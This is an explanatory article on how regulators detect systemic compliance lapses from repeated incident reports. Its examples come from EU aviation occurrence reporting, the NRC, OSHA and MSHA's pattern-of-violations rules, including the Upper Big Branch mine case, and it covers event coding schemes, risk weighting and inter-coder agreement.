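# Detecting systemic compliance lapses from repeated incident reports

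## What event databases record and what a systemic lapse is

Detecting systemic compliance lapses from incident reports is a method of regulatory oversight. A regulator, or anyone else with access to the records, gathers many reports of small failures at an organisation and looks for signs that the organisation keeps breaking the same rule or failing for the same reason. Versions of the method exist in aviation, nuclear power, mining, medicine, chemicals and road transport. Serious accidents in these industries are rare, so a regulator that waited for them would learn slowly and only after serious harm. Minor failures are common and often recorded. The method could also help check whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) keep their voluntary safety promises, although most experience with it comes from older industries.

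### The basic terms

An event is anything that a rule or commitment requires or invites someone to record, whether or not harm followed. For example, a restaurant chain may require its kitchens to keep their refrigerators below 5 °C and check them twice a day. A cook who logs a refrigerator at 9 °C has recorded an event. If head office copies all the kitchen logs into one spreadsheet so that staff can search, count and compare the entries, it has an event database. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when the cook notices that the chicken has been warm all night and throws it away before anyone eats it.

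A breach is a failure to do what a rule or commitment requires, such as skipping a required temperature check. Events and breaches only partly overlap. A refrigerator can break down in a kitchen that follows every rule, and a skipped check may leave only a blank line in the log. A finding is an inspector's documented conclusion that an organisation fell short of a requirement or standard, as when a health inspector notices the blank line and writes it up.

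To count events, one also has to know the reporting threshold, which is the level of seriousness at which someone must report an event. If kitchens have to phone head office only when two or more customers fall ill, head office may never learn of cases involving one customer. Exposure is the amount of activity in which events could have occurred, and it is the denominator of a rate. Ten complaints in a month is a higher rate at a branch that served 500 meals than at one that served 20,000. In aviation the denominator is often the number of flights. Commercial operators in the EU made over 7.7 million flights in 2024, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025).

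A common cause is one underlying weakness that produces several events. If the chain bought a batch of refrigerators with poor door seals, warm refrigerators in eight towns would have a common cause, even if nobody at the chain broke a rule. A systemic lapse is a breach that recurs because of how the organisation works, not because of one isolated error. For example, the Sunday check is missed week after week because the rota leaves nobody on duty to do it. A reprimand may cure an isolated error, but this lapse will continue, even with a different cook, until someone changes the rota.

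### Where the records come from

Operators' own reports give the closest view of events, because staff see near misses that no outsider would notice and often know what led up to them. But these reports depend on staff recognising an event and feeling safe reporting it. Before the EU rewrote its law on aviation event reporting in 2014, officials had found that people feared repercussions if they reported, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014* noted that the performance of reporting systems varied between European states and depended heavily on safety culture inside organisations. A short list of events may therefore mean either that an operator is safe or that its staff under-report.

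Inspectors' findings are the most direct evidence of a breach because they do not depend on the operator's candour and each refers to a requirement or standard. Some regulators publish them. For example, the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Incidents of Non-Compliance (INCs) Online Query* web page lets anyone search and download records of violations in the offshore oil and gas industry. Inspectors miss whatever happens between visits or outside the scope of the inspection, and a rise in findings can simply reflect more frequent inspections.

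Complaints from the public cover places that inspectors do not visit and failures that an operator does not regard as failures or would rather not mention. But a complainant usually sees the outcome and not the cause. A passenger can report a smell of smoke in the cabin but not the maintenance step that a mechanic skipped. Several people may complain about the same event, and hardly anyone complains about a near miss that only the staff noticed.

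Cases collected from the press require no cooperation from the operator or the regulator. This makes them valuable where no duty to report exists, and public databases of AI incidents rely on them for that reason. However, journalists favour events that are new, striking or connected with a famous company, so press coverage tends to miss the repeated, unremarkable failures that matter most for detecting a systemic lapse.

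### How single reports hide a pattern

Individual reports are often too minor to act on. An official who reads that one refrigerator was warm for one night can sensibly decide that no response is needed, and can do so forty times without anyone asking whether forty is too many. Reporting thresholds also keep some events out of the database. Since August 2026, EU aviation rules have required reports of information security incidents, but only those that make a system behave abnormally and may affect its safe functioning (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*). An airline that repeatedly found malware on its systems, but caught it each time before it made any system behave abnormally, could stay below the reporting threshold.

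A pattern can also disappear because officials close each case separately, so the next event of the same kind is likely to be treated as a new case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its own practice after the discovery of damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) found that NRC staff routinely closed a follow-up item once they had sent a notice to the industry or planned an inspection, without making sure that someone would verify the remedy. For example, the NRC had written to plants in 1988 about corrosion from boric acid, and Davis-Besse's operator had committed itself to a programme against it. The NRC then drew up an inspection procedure for such programmes but did not use it at Davis-Besse, and failed to confirm that the operator was still complying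 effectively with its commitment.

Sometimes the events are spread across sites or teams, so nobody sees more than one or two of them. The NRC took 11 months to issue a notice to the industry about a design problem in the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, at the Point Beach plant. In the meantime, Ader and colleagues report, each of the agency's regional offices decided for itself whether the problem mattered elsewhere. They also describe a suspect type of pressure transmitter. The manufacturer could list the utilities that had bought it but did not know whether they had installed it in systems important to safety, and NRC staff had trouble getting that information from the plants.

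Reporters may file the same kind of event under different labels. The EU's aviation rules had no category for cyber incidents when the European Commission reviewed them. A reporter could file one under "meteorological conditions or security-related occurrences", under a failure of air traffic management security, or under aerodrome security, so a search for one label would have missed incidents filed under the other two. The 2026 amendment introduced a single description, abnormal behaviour of a system due to an information security incident, and repeated it across the branches of aviation. Changes in labels can also create a false pattern. Serious incidents in European commercial aviation appeared to peak in 2016, which the Commission attributes to changes in classification. Coding schemes fix the labels in advance to limit both errors.

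### A full cycle: European aviation

European aviation has one of the most complete systems for taking an event from first report to remedy. A 2003 EU directive required states to collect and share reports but contained no provisions on analysing them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers the whole process. It defines an "occurrence" as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or another person, or that could do so if not corrected, which includes near misses.

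Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and several other groups must report events on an official list within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has 72 hours to pass the details to its national authority or, if EASA certified it, to EASA. A voluntary channel accepts reports of events that are not on the list and reports from people who have no duty to report.

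The organisation stores the report in its own database, and the authority stores it in a national one. The authority must transfer the report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in the national database. Every aviation safety regulator and accident investigation body in the EU can search the repository. All these databases must use compatible formats and a common set of categories, and each report must contain certain minimum information and a risk classification.

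The organisation must first analyse its own reports to identify the hazards behind "occurrences or groups of occurrences", so the law covers patterns as well as single events. An organisation that identifies a risk has 30 days from the first notification to send its preliminary results and planned remedies to the authority, and in principle three months to send the final results. It must carry out the remedy and monitor whether it works. The authority follows this up and, if it judges the remedy inadequate, must ensure that the organisation takes further action. Each state also publishes a yearly safety review that identifies trends, and a network of analysts from the states, EASA and the Commission studies the pooled data.

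The European Parliament and Council limit the use of this model to detect breaches by forbidding authorities and organisations to use event reports to attribute blame or liability. States must also refrain from proceedings over unintended infringements that they know about only because someone reported them. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The argument for them is that people do not report events when they are afraid of the consequences. As a result, a cluster of reports can justify corrective action, but an authority that wanted to penalise the organisation would normally need other evidence, such as findings from an inspection.

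### What the Commission's review found

The repository grew from 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 in 2019, with 291,458 arriving in that last year, according to the European Commission's report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020). (EASA had put the 2014 total at 953,633, about 15% lower.) Such growth is weak evidence that flying became more dangerous. When the earlier directive came in, the average intake more than tripled, from 6.6 reports a day in 2003 to 21.4 in 2004, but flying is unlikely to have become three times as hazardous in a year.

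The European Commission's 2021 evaluation credits the Regulation with making reports about 10% more complete. It measured completeness as the average share of reports in which each mandatory field contains an entry. This measure does not show whether the entries are correct or how many events went unreported. On unreported events, the Commission had to rely on stakeholders' opinions. Of 71 stakeholders, 45 believed that the system collects all dangerous occurrences and 41 that it gives a complete and clear picture of the risks. National authorities, who supplied 34 of the survey's 99 full or partial responses, were more confident than the industry. Many national databases also mix mandatory with voluntary reports, so the Commission could not tell how well organisations were fulfilling their duty to report.

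The Commission judged that data quality had improved considerably, but it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the Regulation. Quality checks existed before it, some organisations still had no formal ones, and the authorities did most of the checking by hand. Some states uploaded reports that concerned another state without telling that state, so it could not act on them. The Commission expected a new software platform, released in October 2020, to help with this. EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2*, a web page about the platform, says that pooling the data allows Europe to identify systemic risks, but gives no example of a risk identified this way.

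Analysis and follow-up were the weak part of the cycle. The 2020 report said that the Regulation had played a significant part in improving analysis across the EU, but in the longer evaluation three months later, the European Commission's own staff saw no apparent improvement in analysis or follow-up. The evaluation seems the better guide because it gives reasons. National authorities said that collecting and processing reports left them little time to study them, and fewer than half of the participants in an industry workshop had taken corrective or preventive action as a result of an analysis. Of 25 industry representatives, 23 said it was unclear what happened to a report once the authority had it. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the Regulation came in, but the Commission accepted that it could not separate the effect of reporting from the other factors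 that make flying safer.

The NRC's task force found the same imbalance in 2003. The agency had a large amount of data, but Ader and colleagues found that it carried out few evaluations aimed at spotting recurring events, which they considered a significant weakness. In 1999 the NRC had split up the work of its office for analysing operating data, and the group that took over its broader safety studies was producing about one a year. No unit was responsible for reading all the important sources together, especially the plants' event reports and the inspectors' reports. The task force recommended a clearinghouse within a single organisation to collect and screen the information, pass it to the people who needed it and track what they did about it. Many of the staff it interviewed wanted more such information but asked not to be overwhelmed with items of little significance.

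## When repeated events count as a pattern of breaches

After gathering the reports, an analyst has to decide which of them belong together. "Repeated" can mean that an organisation has broken the same rule again, that the same cause has recurred, that the organisation has broken many different rules, or that several people have reported one event. These situations call for different responses, but they can all produce the same number of records.

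Repeated incident reports can reflect different situations, as four kitchens in a restaurant chain show. In March an inspector finds that one kitchen has skipped its temperature checks because the thermometer is broken. In September she finds skipped checks again, because a new cook did not know about them. The kitchen has broken the same rule twice, for different reasons. At a second kitchen, a gap in the Sunday rota leaves nobody to check the refrigerator, clean the slicer or sign for the fish, so one cause leads to breaches of three rules. A third kitchen breaks a dozen rules in a year with no obvious link between them. At a fourth, a refrigerator fails once, but the cook logs it, a customer complains and an inspector writes a finding, so one event leaves three records.

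Causes are the hardest part to establish. A broken thermometer and an untrained cook look unrelated, but both could result from a manager neglecting equipment and training. How far back to trace a cause requires judgement, and a database entry seldom contains enough information to decide. Legal definitions therefore rely mostly on details an official can record, such as the rule broken and the date and severity of the breach, and leave the cause to a later inspection.

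### Three legal definitions

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety standards, defines a "repeat" violation narrowly, as another citation of the same establishment for the same standard within a fixed period. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, explain that the period was three years until 2008, when OSHA raised it to five. An employer who never corrected the original hazard has committed a different violation, a "failure to abate". Two veteran OSHA administrators told the researchers that inspectors may cite a repeat violation instead, because they then don't have to prove that the hazard was never corrected. The repeat category therefore probably includes some hazards that never went away, along with those that came back.

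The NRC groups some violations by kind instead of by rule, with a separate enforcement track for three categories: violations that involve wilfulness, impede its oversight or have actual safety consequences. Each violation is given a severity level from I to IV (the lowest). Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a regional office may carry out a follow-up inspection if a plant incurs one violation at level I or II, or two at level III, within 12 months. It may also do so after three violations at level IV, or one at level III and two at level IV, if they all fall in the same category. A late report and an inaccurate one could count together even though they break different rules, because both can impede oversight. Violations that the NRC recorded without a formal citation also count.

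Under these criteria, the regional office can choose whether to carry out a follow-up inspection. But whenever staff take an enforcement action of this type, they must check for others in the same area over the previous 12 months, and they should record why they did or did not decide to follow up. Inspectors who follow up must establish whether the company running the plant understands what caused the whole group of violations and how far the problem extends. The number of violations is only a reason to ask whether they have a common cause, as it is in the NRC's separate programme for findings that share a "cross-cutting" weakness.

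The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has the broadest definition. In 1977, Congress gave it power over mines with a "pattern of violations" after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), inspectors had repeatedly cited Scotia for serious violations, which the operator corrected and then let recur. The power covers "significant and substantial" violations, those that could contribute significantly and substantially to a health or safety hazard. A mine that receives a pattern notice faces orders to withdraw miners, which stop work. Congress left the criteria for a pattern to the Secretary of Labor.

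MSHA has changed its criteria for a pattern of violations several times, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). In 1980 it proposed to look for an unusually large number of significant and substantial violations with little sign of improvement, or for a worsening trend. Commenters objected that the proposal was complex, statistical and vague, and MSHA withdrew it in 1985. Under the rule it adopted in 1990, officials looked for repeated violations of one standard, repeated violations of several standards related to the same hazard, or repeated violations arising from an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, meaning worse than ordinary negligence.

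When MSHA revised the rule in 2013, some commenters argued that a pattern had to consist of violations of the same or related standards. MSHA replied that the law contained no such limit and that several different violations often contribute to a dangerous situation. This is a good reason to consider them together, since a mine with poor ventilation, loose coal dust and faulty electrical equipment breaks three rules, and the danger comes from the combination. But the number of unrelated violations also tends to grow with the size of the mine and the hours inspectors spend there, so a high total is weaker evidence of one underlying failure.

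### How often employers break the same rule again

Mendeloff and colleagues studied how often inspectors find the same breach a second time. They started with 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002, in the 29 states where federal OSHA does the inspecting. In each inspection, inspectors had cited a serious violation of at least one of 91 common standards. The researchers matched inspections of the same plant by name, address, industry and workforce size, then checked later inspections over the next ten years for another citation of the same standard. This gave them 181,040 pairs of an earlier citation and a later inspection.

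Breaches recurred more often than official labels suggested. OSHA classed 1.5% of the 942,193 violations it cited in manufacturing in those states between 1992 and 2012 as repeats, and about 0.4% as failures to abate. In the researchers' own data, the median standard was cited again in 4.0% of later inspections. Many of those inspections were unlikely to find the breach, because an inspector who answers a complaint usually looks only at the hazard in the complaint, and a safety specialist seldom cites a health standard. Among planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the median was 7.6%. The rate was above 10% for 33 of the 91 standards and above 20% for seven. It was highest for the general duty to guard machinery (35.9%) and the limits on exposure to dust (30.9%).

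The gap between the 1.5% and the 7.6% shows that particular breaches can recur often even when the official count of repeats is low. It does not mean that OSHA mislabelled most of its repeats, because the first figure is a share of all violations and the second is a share of later inspections. The length of the period also matters. After rising in the first few years, the rates stayed fairly stable for the rest of the decade, which the researchers take as support for OSHA's move from a three-year limit to a five-year one. By the same reasoning, a five-year limit still misses many recurrences.

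Two citations of the same standard can be for different faults. The general guarding standard can apply to a woodworking machine at one inspection and a punch press at the next, and an exposure standard can cover two different chemicals. The figures also partly reflect what inspectors look for. Three retired OSHA officials rated how dangerous a violation of each standard would be, and the standards they rated more dangerous had higher rates of recurrence. So did standards that had led to larger penalties the first time, at least in planned and complaint-driven safety inspections. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases, and they suspect that inspectors look harder for violations they consider important. Even with the stricter measure, most later inspections did not find the same breach again.

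### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an accident at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had a system for finding mines with a potential pattern of violations, but Upper Big Branch was not on its latest list at the time.

For almost 17 years after the 1990 rule took effect, each MSHA district screened mines in its own way, and none put a mine in pattern status. After three fatal accidents in 2006, a committee of three officials designed a national screening method. Two of them told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that they had tried different combinations of criteria until they got a list of mines they thought MSHA could defend. The auditors concluded that the criteria lacked a supportable rationale.

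From June 2007, a computer program searched 24 months of MSHA records. To be flagged, an underground mine had to have, among other criteria, more than 20 significant and substantial citations and more than 20 that had become final orders. MSHA's published criteria gave the threshold as "at least" 20. The mine also needed at least two final orders of a more serious type, such as those for imminent danger. A separate search identified mines with more than five significant and substantial violations of a single standard. A contested citation did not become final until the dispute ended, so it was left out of the count of final orders until then.

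Before placing a listed mine in pattern status, MSHA normally sent the operator a warning letter, and the operator could respond with a plan for improvement. Inspectors then examined the whole mine. The mine avoided pattern status if it had cut its rate of significant and substantial violations by 30% or had brought the rate down to the national average for similar mines. The plans ranged from a one-page memo to more than 80 pages, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried them out. Submitting any plan gave the operator more time, because MSHA then had 90 days from the submission to inspect the mine instead of 60 days from the warning.

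A week after the disaster, officials found an error in the program. It had left out final orders that the operator had neither paid nor contested and for which the government had sent only a first demand letter. Upper Big Branch had eight citations in this category, according to the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010). If the program had counted them, it would have flagged the mine in October 2009, and Massey would very likely have received a warning letter.

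The Department of Labor maintained that the error had no impact on the disaster because the mine reduced its significant and substantial violations by nearly 65% between October and December 2009. The department argued that the mine would therefore have met the target anyway and would not have been in pattern status in April. The error therefore probably did not save the mine from the formal sanction, but this does not show what Massey or the inspectors would have done after a warning. The test itself is also doubtful, because a mine where 29 people died a few months later would have passed it.

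The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found three more errors in the program. The program could count citations that MSHA had withdrawn, count a previous owner's citations against the current one, and include less serious orders in a total meant for serious ones at mines other than coal mines. The auditors ran the original program and a corrected version on the same copy of the data from May 2010. The corrected version listed 21 mines, while the original listed 17, missing five coal mines and wrongly including one. Nobody could tell which mines the errors had affected in earlier years, because MSHA had not kept old copies of its data.

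Decisions by officials removed more mines than the known software errors did. The program flagged 89 mines in five rounds between 2007 and 2009, though MSHA later put the number of rounds at seven. Managers left out ten because of quotas, such as a maximum of three mines per district, which they had set because monitoring each mine took so much work. Another 11 dropped out for other reasons, including closure or recent improvement. Of the 68 that received letters, district managers recommended nine for a pattern notice. MSHA did not enforce its pattern powers against any of them. In three cases its lawyers had doubts about the citations, and in another three the independent commission that hears mine operators' challenges modified the citations.

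The 2013 rule made two main changes. MSHA no longer has to send a warning before it issues a pattern notice, and it can count citations as soon as inspectors issue them. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the body that hears the challenges, later traced both changes to the inspector general's first recommendation. MSHA also committed to publishing its numerical criteria, and it already had an online tool that let operators check their mines against the thresholds every month.

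The main argument for counting citations immediately was that contests delayed final orders. At the end of 2005, operators were contesting just over 4,000 citations and orders. By the time of the new rule, they were contesting nearly 59,000, and the average time to a decision had risen from 214 days in 2005 to 601 days in 2011, according to MSHA. Screening based only on final orders could therefore miss a mine's recent record. Opponents said that operators could now suffer one of MSHA's toughest sanctions over citations that a judge might later overturn. MSHA answered that operators could seek urgent relief once a withdrawal order had followed, and that the commission reviews such requests within 72 hours. Urgent relief makes an error easier to correct, but the operator still bears the initial loss.

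The evidence on the warning letters is mixed. Of the mines that received one and were still operating at the next evaluation, 94% had reduced their rate of significant and substantial citations and orders by at least 30%. Opponents of the change took this as proof that the warnings worked. Some of the improvement may have been chance, since mines selected when their records are at their worst tend to look better the next time. The improvement also did not always last, and at 13 of the 62 mines, compliance deteriorated enough within about two years to justify a second letter. MSHA concluded that the warnings had encouraged some operators to make short-term improvements instead of dealing with the root causes.

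MSHA had not put any mine in pattern status until 2011, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA issues new pattern of violations rule* (2013). The law firm Seyfarth's *MSHA Aggressive Enforcement Activities Under the Pattern of Violation Rules* (2013) reported that the first screening under the new rule led to three notices. More notices show that the power had become easier to use, but not that mines had become safer. As of August 2026, MSHA still had to review every mine's record at least once a year, according to the eCFR's *Pattern criteria*.

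### Large firms, old faults and double counts

A large organisation has more opportunities to repeat a breach. Mendeloff and colleagues found that in planned safety inspections, the re-violation rate was 1.7 percentage points higher at plants with 250 or more employees than at plants with 50 to 99, against an average of 11.75%. But in health inspections that followed a complaint, the larger plants' rate was 3.4 points lower. The researchers' explanation is that a planned inspection usually covers the whole site, so inspectors have more to find at a bigger one, while a complaint inspection concentrates on a particular hazard, which larger plants probably manage better.

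Firms with many sites raise a similar problem. MSHA judges each mine separately, so a company with one serious lapse at each of 40 mines might not have a pattern at any of them. Adding up the lapses across mines would reveal them, but it would also make the company look worse than a single-mine firm that was no safer. A rate per site or per inspection corrects for size but does not show whether the company itself is at fault. To show that, an investigator needs evidence of a shared cause, such as a maintenance schedule that head office imposes on every mine.

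Old faults are difficult for a different reason. Suppose engineers recheck a nuclear plant's original calculations and find a mistake from decades ago. The plant has been in breach all along, but its present managers may have done nothing wrong. The NRC grades findings as green, white, yellow or red, in order of rising importance, and uses those above green to place each plant in one of five columns with increasingly strict oversight. The NRC leaves an old design fault out of this reckoning if it meets four conditions:

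- The plant found the fault through a voluntary initiative.
- The plant corrects it within a reasonable time and takes steps to prevent a recurrence, looking for other failures with similar causes where necessary.
- Routine checks and other recent work were unlikely to have found it earlier.
- It does not reflect a weakness in the plant's current programmes, policies or procedures.

The NRC gives the example of a plant with a yellow finding for an old design fault and a yellow result on one of its performance indicators, the statistics that plants report every quarter. Two yellow results would normally put a plant in the fourth column, but this one goes in the third, and inspectors examine the old fault separately. This is meant to encourage plants to search for hidden faults, which they might avoid doing if every discovery counted against them. The fourth condition is the weak point because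 it requires a judgement about causes, and a plant has an interest in describing its faults as historical. MSHA's program made the opposite mistake when it attributed a previous owner's citations to the current one.

Finally, a single failure, such as a safety pump breaking down, can both lead to an inspection finding and push a performance indicator over its threshold. The NRC does not count both results if they have the same underlying cause. To apply this rule, staff recalculate the indicator without that failure. Suppose an indicator turns white at three failures, and one of a plant's failures led to a white finding. If the plant has had four failures, the other three still turn the indicator white, so both results count. If it has had only three, the remaining two are not enough, and only the finding counts. When staff can choose which result to leave out, they should choose the option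 that leads to stricter oversight.

The rule does not apply across indicators, so a single failure that pushes two of them over their thresholds still counts twice. Workplace inspections can also produce double counts. Mendeloff and colleagues note that OSHA inspectors often cite the general machine-guarding standard together with a more specific one, so one unguarded machine can appear in the records as two violations.

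## How events are classified so that they can be compared

To count repeated breaches, an analyst needs a fixed list of labels so that everyone files the same kind of event under the same name. If the labels describe only the harm, two events with the same cause but different harms will look unrelated.

### Four ways to code one event

Suppose a worn door seal lets a refrigerator in one of the restaurant chain's kitchens warm to 11 °C on a Sunday in July. Nobody is on the rota to check the temperature that day, and on Monday two customers fall ill after eating the chicken. Head office could code this event in four ways.

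| Kind of category | Code for this event | What a count of such codes can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | Temperature check missed | A kitchen that keeps breaking the same rule |
| Harm | Illness, two people | The hazards that hurt the most customers |
| Technical cause | Worn door seal | A faulty batch of equipment in many kitchens |
| Organisational cause | No cover on the Sunday rota | One management failure behind breaches of several rules |

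Classifying incidents by the rule broken usually takes the least interpretation, since the cook either checked the temperature or did not. Harm is also fairly easy to record, but it depends on luck. If both customers had ordered the fish, the same failure would have been recorded as harmless. Head office can use the technical cause to decide what to repair, but replacing the seal would not fix the lack of anyone on duty on Sundays.

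The organisational cause comes closest to identifying a systemic lapse, but it is also the hardest to establish from a short report. The NRC's "cross-cutting" labels for inspection findings are an example. The codes are most useful together. If a kitchen has missed 12 checks in a year and the rota caused nine of them, head office has a much better reason to suspect a systemic lapse than if it knew only that two customers had been ill.

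### The aviation coding system

Many countries classify aviation events with the same detailed coding scheme, or taxonomy. It began as the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now manages the details. ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), a set of training slides, explains how to use the taxonomy.

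A coder first classifies the event by severity as an accident, serious incident or incident, then assigns it to one or more of 37 categories, such as a collision while taxiing. Next, the coder lists what happened in chronological order, giving each step a code and linking it to the aircraft, airport or air traffic unit involved. "Descriptive factors" add detail about each step. "Explanatory factors" cover the reasons, such as a poor fit between people and their equipment, and the coder can name the organisation or person that each one relates to. If several people report the same event, the authority keeps their reports under one file number, so that it counts the event only once.

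The codes can be very specific. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024) match the items on the EU's list of reportable events to numbered codes. Going off the side of the runway has a different code from running off the end. A missing de-icing treatment and the use of the wrong de-icing fluid also have separate codes.

Coders need rules for choosing among so many codes. In the *ECCAIRS Coding Guide*, a checklist written at EASA, Krastins (2010) tells them to read the definitions, to code only facts they have and to be as specific as those facts allow. For example, if the nose wheel failed to come down, they should choose the code for the nose landing gear rather than the general one for landing gear. An analyst can then find the event by searching for either code.

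Krastins also asks coders to favour causes over consequences and to put the steps in the right order. In his example, an aircraft is found beside the runway with broken landing gear. The gear may have broken and sent the aircraft off the runway, or it may have broken because the aircraft left the runway. The two cases call for different remedies, and only the order of the codes distinguishes them. A coder who has established that a fact cannot be obtained should enter "unknown". A blank means that the information is not available yet or that someone still has work to do. An analyst who reads both as "no cause" will underestimate how often a cause occurs.

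Recording events in more detail takes more work. In the European Commission's evaluation of the reporting rules, both organisations and national authorities complained about the extra work of filling in the mandatory fields. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, prefers a shorter list. According to its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, a relatively simple scheme greatly improves data quality, and a category should exist only if people report it often or it is rare but important.

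### Adding up events of different severity

A plain count of incidents gives a scratched wing and a near-collision the same weight. Since January 2021 the EU has had a common method for weighting them, the European risk classification scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). The analyst estimates the worst likely accident the event could have led to and how close it came to that accident, regardless of the actual outcome.

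To rate severity, the analyst picks the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas", such as a mid-air collision, and estimates how many people could have died. The accident type and the estimate together determine a severity letter. For a mid-air collision, the letter is X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19 and I for one. The letter E covers accidents with only injuries or minor damage, and A means that no accident was likely.

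For probability, the analyst looks at eight barriers that can prevent an accident. They come in a fixed order and have different weights:

- Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5)
- Planning before the flight (2)
- Regulations and procedures that people follow (3)
- Human awareness and action (2)
- Warning systems (3)
- Late recovery (1)
- "Protections", which include luck (1)
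- Low energy, for a few less violent kinds of accident (1)

The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident, then adds its weight to those of any later barriers still in place. The score is half of this total, rounded up, and ranges from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

Suppose that two airliners with 180 people each are on converging paths until a warning sounds and the pilots climb away. The event's letter is X. The warning system has a weight of 3, and the two later barriers that apply, late recovery and protections, add 1 each. The total of 5 gives a score of 3, so the event is an X3, in the yellow band for elevated risk. If the warning had failed and the pilots had swerved at the last moment, the total would have been 2 and the event an X1, in the red band for high risk.

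Each score also has a numerical value, so that analysts can add up many events. An X3 is worth 1,000 and an X1 is worth 100,000, so one last-moment escape counts as much as 100 timely warnings. This weighting makes sense for deciding which hazards are most likely to kill people, but it is a poor way to look for systemic lapses. An X6 is worth 1, so forty of them at the same airline would add up to only 40, compared with 1,000 for a single X3. The Commission recognises that low-risk events can add to risk when combined and wants them kept for deeper analysis. Analysts looking for repeated breaches still need plain counts by rule or cause.

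The score also does not show whether anyone broke a rule. Following procedures is part of the third barrier, and if the warning system stopped the event, the analyst does not count any earlier barriers. Two near-collisions can therefore both be scored X3 even if only one of the crews followed procedures.

### What a single root cause leaves out

Accidents often have several causes, but some forms have room for only one. If the restaurant chain's form had one box for the cause, the kitchen manager would probably enter "worn door seal" for the July event, which is true, easy to prove and less embarrassing than the rota. After forty such reports, head office would order new seals but have no data showing a problem with the rota. A single box also makes coders less consistent, because two people can choose different causes for the same event and both be right.

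The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, encountered the problem with gas pipelines. Following its *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), the board recommended that the pipeline incident form allow multiple root causes when several threats had interacted (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2015). For example, corrosion might thin a pipe's wall until a small ground movement breaks the pipe. If the operator can enter only corrosion, the regulator will underestimate how often ground movement contributes to failures.

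Researchers can sometimes recover missing causes from a reporter's written account. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* recoded the free text of patient safety reports from England and Wales with a scheme that allows several incident types per report. It listed in chronological order the diagnostic error, the mistakes that led up to it (such as test results that nobody followed up), and other factors such as tired staff. This method takes a lot of reading and cannot recover what the reporter never wrote down.

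Allowing several causes per event makes counting slightly harder. A hundred events might have 170 cause codes between them, so the analyst should report how many events have each code and expect the percentages to add up to more than 100%.

### How far coders agree

If two people code the same event differently, some patterns in the database will come from the coders and not from the organisations. Suppose a new coder takes over in January and writes "staffing" where her predecessor wrote "training". Staffing problems will appear to rise that month, even if nothing has changed in the kitchens.

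The simplest test is to have two people code the same events separately and see how often they agree. But they would sometimes agree by chance, especially if most events belong to one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 events into "equipment" and "staffing". Each puts 80 events under equipment, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance they would both choose equipment 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose staffing 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

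The low figure reflects a real problem. Given these numbers, the coders must have agreed on 70 equipment events and 10 staffing events. Each coder labelled 20 events as staffing, so they agreed on only half of the events each put in that smaller class. A regulator that suspects an organisation is short of staff needs to identify the staffing events.

O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested how closely people agree when they code the same accident using the US Department of Defense's version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). HFACS sorts the human causes of accidents into four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to the influence of the organisation, and the Department had added 147 detailed codes. After two hours of practical training in the system, 123 naval aviators on a safety course each coded one of two real accidents.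 O'Connor measured their agreement with a statistic that, like kappa, runs from 0 for random ratings to 1 for complete agreement, and treated 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement.

The aviators agreed much more about what had not caused the accidents than about what had. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% passed the agreement threshold of 0.6 for one accident and 88% for the other. At least half of the aviators chose each of seven codes for the first accident and ten for the second, but none of these 17 codes reached the threshold. For example, 71% chose "checklist error" for the first accident, which gave an agreement score of only 0.16.

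O'Connor also compared the aviators' choices with those of two experts. The experts thought that both accidents involved routine or widespread violations, the code that comes closest to a systemic lapse. Only 14% of the aviators chose that code for the first accident and 48% for the second. The test covered only two accidents and the coders were still learning, but it suggests that inexperienced coders can miss the systemic lapses that a regulator most wants to find.

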